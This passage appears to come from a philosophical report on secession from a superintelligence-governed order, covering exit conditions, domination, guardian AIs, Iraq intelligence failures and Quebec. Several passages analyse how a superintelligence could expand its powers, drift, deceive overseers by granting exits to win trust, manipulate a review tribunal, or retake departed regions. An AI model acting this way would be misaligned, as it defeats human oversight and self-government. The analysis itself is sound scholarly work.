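| Control of entry | Keeps it | Must admit inspectors | Must admit inspectors | Must admit inspectors anywhere |
| Research | Loses the forbidden projects | Also loses large AI projects | Loses much of AI and biology | Can do almost nothing unseen |
| Privacy | Keeps it | Data centre users lose some | Everyone with a computer loses some | Loses nearly all of it |
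| Freedom from supervision | Keeps it | Loses it at one site | Loses most of it | Loses it |

A chip limit with inspections affects every row, but it leaves the region in control of nearly everything that governments spend their time on. The region would still decide what schools teach, how much tax people pay and what counts as a crime. Residents who never enter the data centre might not notice the inspectors for years.

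Under the tags, the region's parliament could still pass almost any law. But the region could hardly bargain with the superintelligence, which would overhear every cabinet meeting, including those in which ministers decided what to ask it for and what they would settle for.

The loss also depends on why people are leaving. A religious community that wants to live under its own law might give up all its AI chips and lose nothing it valued. For people who are leaving because they don't want an AI to watch them, inspections would defeat the purpose. A region should also consider how the conditions could change after independence. If dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build every year, a region that leaves with a limit on chips could face monitoring of every computer within five years.

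### Independent countries admit inspectors

More than 180 countries have promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, and most of them admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries such as Japan and Brazil are still considered independent. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a blog post about global institutions, argues that the IAEA can impose rules on smaller countries because its task is so limited. If activists tried to use it to promote gay rights in Iran, the post predicts, the agency would lose its credibility and Iran would get nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could inspect the region's data centre without ending the region's independence, as long as it did not use the inspections to change the region's divorce law.

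A ban on starting a pandemic also doesn't deprive the region of anything self-government was supposed to provide, because no country's independence includes a right to start one.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) defends the even stronger claim that people should want a superintelligence to be able to overrule them. He imagines two futures in which humans grow decadent and decide to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten their comfort. They go ahead in the first future because their AI cannot act against human interests, while in the second it can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, although its people are less free. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible, but not so much that nothing could stop them from committing an atrocity. He applies this to rogue nations and terrorist groups too, though he is not confident that a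 friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

This is a good argument for stopping atrocities, but a much weaker one for supervising people who have not planned any. Luck himself says that preventing harm does not always justify interference. He would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly. Nobody has a right to drive drunk, but the police would need a further justification to test every driver every morning. Most of what the region loses under the stricter conditions comes from this kind of supervision. A ban on making deadly germs would hardly burden its people, but cameras to enforce the ban would burden them heavily, even though almost none of them would ever have made a germ.

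### How the conditions differ from a treaty

Japan chose to join the NPT and can leave on three months' notice, whereas the region would have to accept conditions from the power it was trying to leave in order to leave at all. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because Austria and Ukraine also signed under pressure, and accepting harsh terms can still be worthwhile.

More troubling, the conditions would not bind the superintelligence itself. The region would also give up the research that might one day let it check what the superintelligence is doing.

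The conditions might also never end. Rost discusses the dictators of ancient Rome, to whom the Senate gave full authority in an emergency for no more than six months. Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost thinks this arrangement worked because a dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. A superintelligence would be under none of these pressures. If the agreement set an end date, everyone could see whether the superintelligence had met it, but nobody could enforce it.

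The superintelligence might also extend its powers over the region. Rost describes three ways a superintelligence with a limited role above human governments could gain more power, and a departed region would probably be exposed to all three. First, the region's parliament might hand over powers voluntarily. If the superintelligence could predict epidemics far better than the health ministry, the parliament might sensibly ask it to take over that job, then water safety, then the hospitals. Each vote would be democratic, but the region could end up with little left to run. Second, the superintelligence might act without permission in a crisis, and people might be grateful enough to approve it afterwards. Third, a condition might be vaguely worded. If the agreement bans AI that "manipulates the public", someone has to decide whether that includes a persuasive teaching program.

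Rost suggests a different remedy for each: a constitution that makes powers hard to give away, emergency procedures agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about boundaries. The region could adopt the first on its own, for example by requiring a new vote every five years on any power it had handed over. The other two would need the superintelligence's cooperation.

### Freedom when nobody interferes

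A region may be less free under light conditions that the superintelligence can change at any time than under heavier ones that the superintelligence can't change alone. Rost relies on Philip Pettit's distinction between interference and domination, which explains why. Roughly, interference is arbitrary when the people it affects have no control over it, and having the power to interfere in this way is domination, even if the power is never used. In an example that Luck repeats, Pettit compares a dominated person to a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

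Interference and domination can occur separately. A tax inspector interferes with a shopkeeper but does not dominate her if elections and fair courts control what inspectors may do. A kind master who never gives his slave an order still dominates him. If the region helped write its inspection rules and had to agree to any change, it would face interference but comparatively little domination. If it left without conditions but the superintelligence could take it back at any time, it would be dominated even without interference. Removing the conditions would therefore not be enough to make the region free.

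This matters even if the superintelligence never intervenes. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper that applies this idea of freedom to AI, points out that a slave will probably adjust what he does to suit his master, because he expects the master to step in otherwise. The master therefore controls him without intervening. Suppose the region's parliament wants to open an institute to study viruses. The exit agreement allows it, but some members worry about how the superintelligence will react, so parliament drops the plan. The next year it drops a plan for a new kind of computer. After twenty years the superintelligence might never have intervened, and an outsider might take this as proof that the region was free.

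Finland was in a similar position during the Cold War. It kept its elections and market economy, but its politicians and newspapers generally avoided criticizing the Soviet Union, which had the power to punish them. Finland's independence was limited but still well worth having, and few Finns would have wanted to change places with the Estonians, who lived inside the Soviet Union.

Domination is also a poor reason to stay, because the people who remain are just as much in the superintelligence's power. Rost argues that the usual republican remedies, such as better oversight or new officials, cannot remove domination that comes from a permanent gap in ability, and he calls for new theory. But Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, so the region could still try to reduce it. For example, the superintelligence could agree to keep its robots at least a day's travel from the border.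 It would still have the power to intervene, but not on a whim, and everyone would see the robots approaching.

### Could a guardian forbid only the dangerous thing?

Several writers have imagined powerful guardians with limited tasks. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes twelve possible futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one of them, a superintelligence called the Gatekeeper interferes only as much as necessary to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. People have helpful robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, and some have merged with machines, but technological progress is "forever stymied".

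Under a Gatekeeper, the region would keep its laws, police and borders, but its research could never go beyond a certain point, so even a narrow prohibition can have very wide effects. The Gatekeeper would also do nothing about a plague, because it acts only against superintelligence. Anyone worried about the region's laboratory would therefore want to give the Gatekeeper a second task.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposes an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a huge number of robots. It would keep people safe from their own technology while they worked out how to create far more powerful AI that shared their values. Goertzel dislikes being restricted, but he compares the Nanny to government, which he considers offensive but necessary. The Nanny would have to hand over control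 within 200 years, and would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that most humans would firmly oppose. Its many tasks would also include helping to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and stopping any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals.

These tasks give the Nanny very broad powers. If its only task were to prevent catastrophes, it could forbid the region only those technologies that made catastrophes harder to prevent. Since it must also end scarcity, it could forbid a technology that merely disrupted its economic plans. The protection for majorities would not help a region this small. Nor would the 200-year limit necessarily free the region, because the Nanny must hand control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel's later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would hold back the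 most powerful AI forever.

A less capable guardian would not necessarily be easier to trust, either. According to the short reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making any superhuman AI friendly.

Robert Nozick's framework for utopia, in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, relies on a minimal state. People may form any kind of community they like, including very strict ones. The state stops communities from attacking one another and protects each person's right to leave.

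The blogger Scott Alexander develops a similar idea in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), and his version shows how such a guardian can grow. A wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. The colonies live by whatever rules they choose, under a central government called UniGov, which gains powers one after another:

1. It bans war between communities and collects contributions for an army to enforce the ban.
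2. It stops harm that crosses borders, such as carbon emissions, using the army if a community refuses to comply.
3. It controls some of the flow of information. If a community wants to live without television, nobody may import television sets there.
4. It guarantees that anyone can leave. Its embassies hand out free tickets, and it will burn down a city that tries to hold somebody back.
5. It regulates how parents raise children, and makes every child attend a class in which one of its representatives describes the other communities.
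6. It taxes people who benefit from one community's expensive schools and then move somewhere with lower taxes.

Alexander still considers this a very small government, and each of its powers has a sensible reason. The rules about children follow from the right to leave, because a child who has never heard of anywhere else can't choose to go there. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a work on alternatives to the nation state, similarly argues that nobody can give up the right to know about other communities, since that would undermine the right to leave. It argues for a right to basic education on the same grounds, and asks whether people must also keep enough resources to start again elsewhere. A guardian that protected only the right to leave would still have reasons to enter schools and perhaps to redistribute money.

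The region could easily lose control of its schools for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI, even if it never built anything dangerous. The superintelligence might reasonably want to protect the 600,000 residents who preferred to stay under its rule, and children who had no vote. To guarantee that any of them could return, it might need offices in the region, a say in what schools taught about the outside world, and a way to punish officials who stopped people from leaving.

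*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, asks who would control UniGov's army and write its lessons. It objects that the islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say, and that the centre makes all the important decisions. Another reader answered that Alexander offered a model for thinking about politics, not a plan. That is a fair defence of the essay, but the region would still want to know who controlled the centre.

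*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* proposes a rule against this kind of growth: the more urgent a danger is, the fewer other tasks the body handling it should have. One reason is that a government with too many tasks does them badly, which would hardly apply to a superintelligence. The other is that people stop trusting an institution that uses an emergency to pursue unrelated aims, which would apply to a superintelligence just as much as to a government.

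### Would self-government inside the order be just as good?

The superintelligence could offer the region self-government without independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anna Stilz thinks a persistently alienated minority deserves some change in its institutions if its aims are compatible with basic justice and the change is feasible. She expects most such claims to lead to more autonomy inside the state. To justify leaving, a minority would normally also need to have suffered an injustice.

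Suppose the region can choose between autonomy and independence. Under either, it would run its schools, courts, police and taxes, and the superintelligence would inspect the data centre and control the dangerous germs. The only visible difference on the first day might be the flag.

Independence would matter more when unforeseen questions arose. Autonomous regions often have only the powers that the central government has granted them, whereas an independent country has every power it has not given up. Suppose the region at first decides 90 of 100 kinds of question under either arrangement. Over the next generation, 50 new kinds arise, 10 of which concern dangerous technology. If the region were independent but had given up its powers over dangerous technology, it would decide 130 of the 150, or 87%. If it had only its granted powers, it would decide 90, or 60%.

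An autonomy agreement could instead give the region all powers the agreement does not list, as the United States Constitution does for the states and the people. That limit on the central government might not last. According to the blog post on narrow mandates, Franklin Roosevelt used the Great Depression to violate the one in the Constitution.

Independence is also harder to take away than autonomy. Serbia removed most of Kosovo's autonomy in 1989 by changing its own constitution. Taking back an independent region would be an invasion, and other departed regions would recognize it as one. Buchanan's theory gives autonomous groups some protection, because it treats persistent breaches of autonomy agreements as grounds for a right to secede. According to the encyclopedia, he has considered adding a state's refusal to negotiate about autonomy as another ground. But a superintelligence willing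 to respect a right to secede would probably have kept the autonomy agreement, and one that broke its promises could break an independence agreement too.

The residents might have more influence over the rules they live under if they stayed. If the superintelligence stopped counting their idealized values when they left, other people's values would determine the limits on their chips and germs. Norway accepts a similar arrangement. Its voters twice rejected joining what is now the European Union, but it adopts much of the EU's law in return for access to the EU's market, and it has no vote on that law. Unlike the region, Norway can cancel its arrangement with a year's notice. The superintelligence could reduce the residents' loss of influence by continuing to count their values when it set rules that bound them.

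The 600,000 who want to stay would clearly do better under autonomy. Many of the others may want independence mainly so that their laws are their own rather than ones the superintelligence has allowed. That difference is hard to measure, but it matters to people who have already accepted that they will govern themselves less well. In practice, independence would be valuable mostly because the region could decide new questions for itself.

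### Four tests for a hollow right

Nobody seems to have proposed a way to tell a reasonable exit condition from one that makes independence hollow. The following tests are this report's own suggestion:

1. Does the condition prevent a specific harm that its supporters can name?
2. Would anything less intrusive work?
3. Can the region get somebody to review the condition and change it if the reasons for it no longer hold?
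4. Do the people who stay have to obey it too?

A limit on chips could pass the first test, because its supporters can say what they fear, such as an AI that designs deadly diseases, and how much computing it would take to train one. A ban on "research that threatens stability" would fail that test. Tagging everyone would fail the second test as long as inspecting the data centre was enough, but might pass once somebody could build a dangerous AI at home.

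Letting the region ask for a condition to be reconsidered is not enough to meet the third test. Rost describes a procedure that lets national parliaments object to a proposed EU law when they think the matter should be left to individual countries. If the objections carry at least a third of the votes, the European Commission has to review its proposal, but it may then go ahead anyway. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about workers' right to take collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said this was because it lacked support among the member governments. A superintelligence would not need any government's support, so it could easily ignore such an objection. A real review would require someone other than the superintelligence to have the final say, and it is hard to know who that could be.

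The fourth test should cover a condition's effects as well as its wording. Suppose a ban on advanced medical AI applies to everyone except the superintelligence. The people who stay lose very little, because the superintelligence develops their medicines, but the seceding region might lose its only way of developing new ones. To treat both groups equally, the superintelligence would have to share its medicines with the region.

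A condition could pass all four tests and still leave the region with almost no independence. If anyone with a home computer could cause a catastrophe, constant monitoring of everybody might be the least intrusive measure that worked, and the people who stayed would have to accept it too. The superintelligence should not then call the region independent. It would be more honest to refuse exit for the time being, explain the danger, offer self-government inside the order, and commit to reconsidering when better defences are ready.

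## Who should decide that a group is too dangerous to leave, and what if the decider is wrong?

If a superintelligence refuses to let a region leave, it settles a dispute about its own authority. The English philosopher John Locke discusses an objection to such rulings in *The Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690). He imagines people who live without a government and may each punish anyone who breaks the moral law. He expects critics to object that this makes people judges in their own cases. Self-love would make them favour themselves and their friends, and anger would make them punish others too harshly.

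Locke agrees, and says government is the proper remedy. But he denies that absolute monarchy cures the problem, because "absolute monarchs are but men". Such a ruler still judges his own case, and his subjects must submit whether "reason, mistake or passion" leads him. Locke thinks they would be better off with no government, where a person who judged badly would at least have to answer to everyone else.

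Some of this does not apply to a superintelligence, which need not have any self-love or desire for revenge and would lose much less than a king if a region left. But it could still make mistakes, and its impartiality would do little to help people who must submit to a mistaken ruling. It could also be biased without being selfish. To decide whether the region would be safe after leaving, the superintelligence has to compare the region's government with its own. If it overrates how well it looks after people, it will refuse too often and believe each refusal is well justified.

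If the region alone decided that it was safe, it would also be judging its own case, because everyone else would share the risk. Locke's solution is a common judge with authority over both sides. An AI-governed order can't easily provide one, since nobody has authority over the superintelligence.

### A better forecaster

The obvious defence of letting the superintelligence decide is that it would predict the future better than any human panel. If a panel would release one in ten dangerous groups and the superintelligence only one in a thousand, letting the panel decide could lead to millions of deaths.

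But even a very accurate forecaster can be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose 1,000 groups apply to leave, one is dangerous, and the superintelligence misjudges 1% of the harmless ones. It will refuse the dangerous group and about ten harmless ones, so about ten of its eleven refusals will be mistakes. Preventing one catastrophe may well justify ten mistaken refusals, but because most of the refused groups would be harmless, there is good reason to compensate them and review their cases.

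People would also find it hard to check the forecasts that matter most. On ordinary questions, they could compare the superintelligence's forecasts with what happened. If it gives each of 1,000 events a 10% chance, about 100 should happen. But if it refuses to let a region go, nobody finds out what the region would have done. Suppose it lets ten regions go and puts the chance of a catastrophe from each at 1%. If it is right, the chance of no catastrophe is about 90%. If the true figure is 5%, that chance is still about 60%, so a century without a catastrophe would not show which figure was correct.

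The superintelligence could make its forecasts easier to test by predicting earlier steps. For example, it might predict that the region's scientists will try within a year to make a certain germ more contagious. After a year, everyone could see whether they had tried. The superintelligence could not publish all its evidence, because some might teach people how to make a weapon.

Good forecasting also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. People could agree that the region had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about whether two million people should lose self-government because of it. The superintelligence could give excellent evidence without making the decision, just as courts often hear experts who know far more than the jury but leave the verdict to the jury. But a court can usually find another expert to challenge the first, and no other expert could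 match a superintelligence.

### Iraq in 2003

The United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, saying they had to disarm it of weapons of mass destruction. The WMD Commission (2005), which investigated the American intelligence for the president, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about those weapons. The agencies had reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably had a chemical stockpile. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991, and they found no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones.

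According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, the agencies had good reason to be suspicious, because Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors. But over time their suspicion became a presumption, and analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. When Iraq tried to buy aluminium tubes, most agencies thought it wanted them to enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rockets as a cover story, so evidence against the theory ended up supporting it.

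A search that found nothing should have lowered their estimate of the danger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a region is hiding a weapon, and that an inspection would miss a hidden weapon 40% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance should fall to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. After three independent inspections find nothing, it should be about 6%. Someone who treats each empty building as proof of clever hiding will never lower their estimate below 50%.

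Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily briefing made such problems worse, because frequent articles on the same subject looked like confirmation even when they came from a single source. A superintelligence would probably be better at spotting a liar. But everything the public knew about a region's danger might come from the superintelligence, and agreement among a thousand copies of it would add little confirmation if they all had the same flaw.

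The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. If that is right, the analysts made a disastrous mistake in good faith, so a superintelligence's good intentions would not rule out a similar one.

Britain's own Iraq Inquiry, led by John Chilcot, says in its *Executive Summary* that the judgements about Iraq relied too heavily on its past behaviour. Corbyn's *My statement on Sir John Chilcot's report* quotes the inquiry's finding that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee nor the policy community ever examined whether Iraq might no longer have the weapons. MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016) reports Chilcot's conclusions that the government presented the threat with unjustified certainty and that military action was not a last resort. By 2009, the war had killed more than 100,000 Iraqis, nearly 4,500 Americans and 179 British service members.

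A government also judges its own case if it can bypass an outside judge when it expects to lose, as Britain and the United States did before invading Iraq in 2003. On 14 March, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Prime Minister Tony Blair insisted to the French president that the UN Security Council must decide whether Iraq had cooperated. Three days later, Britain and its co-sponsors announced that they would not put their resolution to a vote, because they could not get it passed. The invasion went ahead although most of the Council thought that Iraq could be disarmed peacefully.

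American agencies had earlier made the opposite mistake. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. This made them more suspicious in later years. A procedure designed only to prevent another Iraq war might therefore miss a real weapons programme.

### Quebec, where neither side decides alone

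In a 1995 referendum, Quebec came within about one percentage point of a majority for sovereignty. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether the province could legally leave on its own. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the court ruled that Quebec could not, but also that the rest of Canada could not ignore a vote to leave.

The Court said that if a clear majority in Quebec voted to leave on a clear question, both sides would have to negotiate. Quebec could not dictate the terms, since "that would not be a negotiation at all", and the rest of Canada could not ignore the vote. The negotiators would represent two legitimate majorities, one in Quebec and one in Canada as a whole, and neither majority would automatically prevail. The negotiators would also have to protect minorities, including aboriginal peoples. The Court accepted that honest negotiations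 might fail, and declined to say what would happen then.

Under a rule like this, the region's 70% vote would not entitle it to independence, but the superintelligence could not refuse without explaining its objection and answering the region's proposals. The region would have to make an offer to the 600,000 residents who wanted to stay. This seems a good way to handle a security objection, because the danger often depends on what the region takes with it.

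The Court left politicians to judge whether a majority and a question were clear, and said that judges would not supervise the political side of the talks. The Government of Canada's *Draft Bill to give effect to the requirement for clarity* then gave the federal House of Commons an important role in that decision. Quebecers elect only a minority of the House's members, so one side of the dispute was again partly the judge.

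The Supreme Court of Canada expected that a side that negotiated unreasonably would lose legitimacy, and that other countries might consider this when deciding whether to recognize Quebec. This matters to a human government because it needs voters, lenders and allies. The region could adopt the Canadian procedure, but a superintelligence that doesn't need their support would lack most of the reasons governments have to follow the procedure.

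The Court also held that Quebec had no right to leave under international law, partly because Quebecers had meaningful access to government. It said that a state that represents all its people equally may keep its territory. It is unclear whether an AI-governed order would qualify. The superintelligence might weigh the region's interests more fairly than any parliament, but the residents could not hold its office or vote it out. The order would qualify if representation only requires counting people's interests, but probably not if people have to take part in governing.

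### Exit as insurance

A superintelligence could judge the region correctly and still be wrong about what people value. Suppose it underestimates how much people need to do difficult things for themselves, and makes life a little too easy. If no society existed outside its rule, people everywhere would lose the same skills and satisfactions at the same time, with no one to compare themselves with. The superintelligence's understanding of human values would then be what engineers call a single point of failure, a part whose failure brings down the whole system.

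An independent region could help everyone else by preserving something they had lost and by showing them that they had lost it. This argument goes further than Buchanan's point that some groups will join a union only if they can leave it, because it gives people who are content with the order a reason to want others to be able to leave.

The region is useful as insurance only if it escapes the superintelligence's mistake. If it gets all its medicines, textbooks and advice from the superintelligence, it may well make the same mistake.

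The value of this insurance can be compared with the danger of letting the region leave. Let *p* be the chance that the order is seriously wrong, *s* the chance that the region's exit would then save something, and *V* the value of what it would save. Let *c* be the chance that exit causes a catastrophe and *L* the loss if it does. Leaving aside what self-government is worth to the residents, exit is better than refusal when

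*p* × *s* × *V* > *c* × *L*.

Suppose that everything humanity could lose is worth 100, and that the catastrophe would destroy all of it. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the order is wrong, a 20% chance that exit would help if it is, and that exit would save 5 if it helped. The insurance that exit provides is then worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.1, so exit is worth allowing if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.1 percentage points. These figures are invented, and the table changes them one at a time.

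| Assumption | Value of the insurance | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The order is only 1% likely to be wrong | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Exit saves only the region's own people, 0.025% of humanity | 0.0005 | 1 in 200,000 |
| The region's example lets everyone recover half of what humanity could lose | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| The catastrophe kills 15% of humanity, so *L* is 15 | 0.1 | 1 in 150 |

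The third and fourth rows differ by a factor of 2,000, so the case for insurance depends mostly on whether people outside the region would learn from it and could act on what they learned. If they couldn't, the region would have room to save only one person in 4,000.

The group in the earlier example, with a 0.1% risk every year, or 9.5% over a century, fails in every row. If defences stopped 99.9% of its attempts, the risk over a century would be about 1 in 10,000, and the group would fail clearly only in the third row. Bostrom says that people who value living in a sovereign state may reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative is something like a nuclear holocaust. That seems right, but the table is about a small chance of such a disaster, which is a harder case.

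The first few departures provide most of the insurance. If each region independently has a 20% chance of revealing the same mistake, the tenth region matters only if the other nine have missed it, and the chance of that is 0.8^9, or about 13%. The highest acceptable risk therefore falls from 1 in 1,000 for the first region to about 1 in 7,500 for the tenth, while the total danger grows with every departure.

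Exit conditions can make it worthwhile to let a region leave, even though they reduce the value of the insurance. Suppose the region would add a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 0.2, which is more than the 0.1 that the insurance is worth. Banning the most dangerous research might reduce the risk to 0.02% and halve the value of the insurance. The expected loss would then be 0.02 and the benefit 0.05, so the superintelligence should let the region go.

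Somebody has to estimate *p*, so Locke's objection applies again. If the superintelligence puts its chance of being seriously wrong at only 0.1%, the highest acceptable risk falls to 1 in 100,000, and it would refuse to let a region leave if that posed a risk of 1 in 10,000. Someone who put the chance at 10% would let the same region go. A mistaken superintelligence might also misjudge its own reliability, so people should not leave that estimate entirely to it.

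### Would a bad superintelligence let anyone leave?

A serious weakness of the insurance argument is that exit would probably fail when people needed it most. A superintelligence that turned out to be hostile or indifferent to people would be unlikely to let a region go because of an old promise. It might let the region think it was independent and retake it later.

This is a good reason to make *s* small, but not zero. The starting figures could describe an order with a 6% chance of being so bad that it would ignore any right to leave, and a 4% chance of being moderately wrong. If exit saves something in half of the moderate cases, its overall chance of helping is 2%, the same as 10% × 20%. If the chance of a moderate error were only 1%, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 1 in 4,000.

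Moderate errors are a plausible danger in an order that governs by idealized values. A superintelligence might keep its word and care about people but misunderstand what they would want after reflection. It could be slightly wrong about religion, work or privacy without wanting to dominate anyone, and it would probably still respect an exit agreement.

Slow drift is a harder case. A superintelligence that is reliable now might change over fifty years, so it would honour a departure today but not one in 2080. This is a reason to let some groups leave early, before anyone knows whether they will be needed. But a superintelligence that had drifted far enough could bring them back under its control.

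The right to leave might still give people a warning. If the superintelligence had published its rule on exits and followed it for decades, a sudden run of refusals to harmless groups would be a sign that something had changed. The warning would be useful only if people could respond, perhaps by suspending the superintelligence while it still accepted suspension. A long record of letting groups leave would be weaker evidence that the superintelligence was trustworthy, because a deceptive one could let a few small regions go to win everyone's trust.

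### Making a refusal answerable

Publishing the grounds for each refusal would make mistakes easier to find. The Iraq case suggests that these should include the amount of evidence, the number of independent sources behind it, and what finding would change the decision. American agencies did not tell policymakers how thin their evidence was, and serious doubts about Curveball never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell before he made the case against Iraq at the United Nations. If some details were too dangerous to publish, a few outsiders could read them in confidence. The superintelligence should also publicly withdraw any ground that proves false.

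An independent tribunal could then hear the case. Its members might come from the region, the rest of the order and groups that had already left, so that neither side controlled it. They could review the superintelligence's forecast without being better forecasters, by asking whether it had considered the innocent explanation, whether its earlier predictions about the region had come true, and whether a condition on leaving would deal with the danger.

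But the tribunal would depend on the superintelligence for much of its evidence, and the superintelligence might be able to persuade the tribunal's members of almost anything. They could consult a weaker AI built by other people, though it might miss a subtle deception. The superintelligence could also ignore the verdict. The best solution might be to design it from the start not to block an exit without the tribunal's consent. It would then no longer have final authority on that question, and the order would be slightly less AI-governed than the one imagined here.

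The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to stop a group from leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places it there when the right to secede is pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. It should also fall there because a harmless region cannot prove that it has no hidden laboratory.

The superintelligence should have to show beyond reasonable doubt that the danger is real, by describing how a region could cause a catastrophe and giving evidence that it is able to. Requiring proof beyond all doubt would be too demanding. Thornton's *Chilcot report system under strain* quotes the inquiry's view that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair that the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. That might be a sensible standard for starting a war, but nobody can prove beyond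 doubt that a region will release a plague, and a 5% chance would be reason enough to stop it.

Refusals should also expire, perhaps after five years, unless the superintelligence makes a fresh case. The Independent's *Chilcot report* quotes Chilcot as saying that military action "might have been necessary at some point" but that there was no imminent threat in March 2003. The right answer can change from year to year, and regular review makes it less likely that a suspicion will become a presumption.

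Repeated reviews favour the applicant, because a dangerous region needs to be cleared only once. If each review has an independent 1% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance that at least one of twenty reviews over a century does so is about 18%. They also help harmless regions that were wrongly refused, but less so if the same superintelligence makes the same mistake every time. A new panel and new inspections would help these regions more than another hearing of the old evidence.

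The rule must also settle what happens if the tribunal cannot agree by the deadline. If the refusal continues, the superintelligence has little reason to cooperate with the review. If the region is free to leave, a deadlock could release a group that might start a pandemic. A compromise would be to let the region leave with everything except the disputed equipment. The region of two million, for example, might keep its power plants and data centre while the laboratory stayed under the superintelligence's control until the next review.
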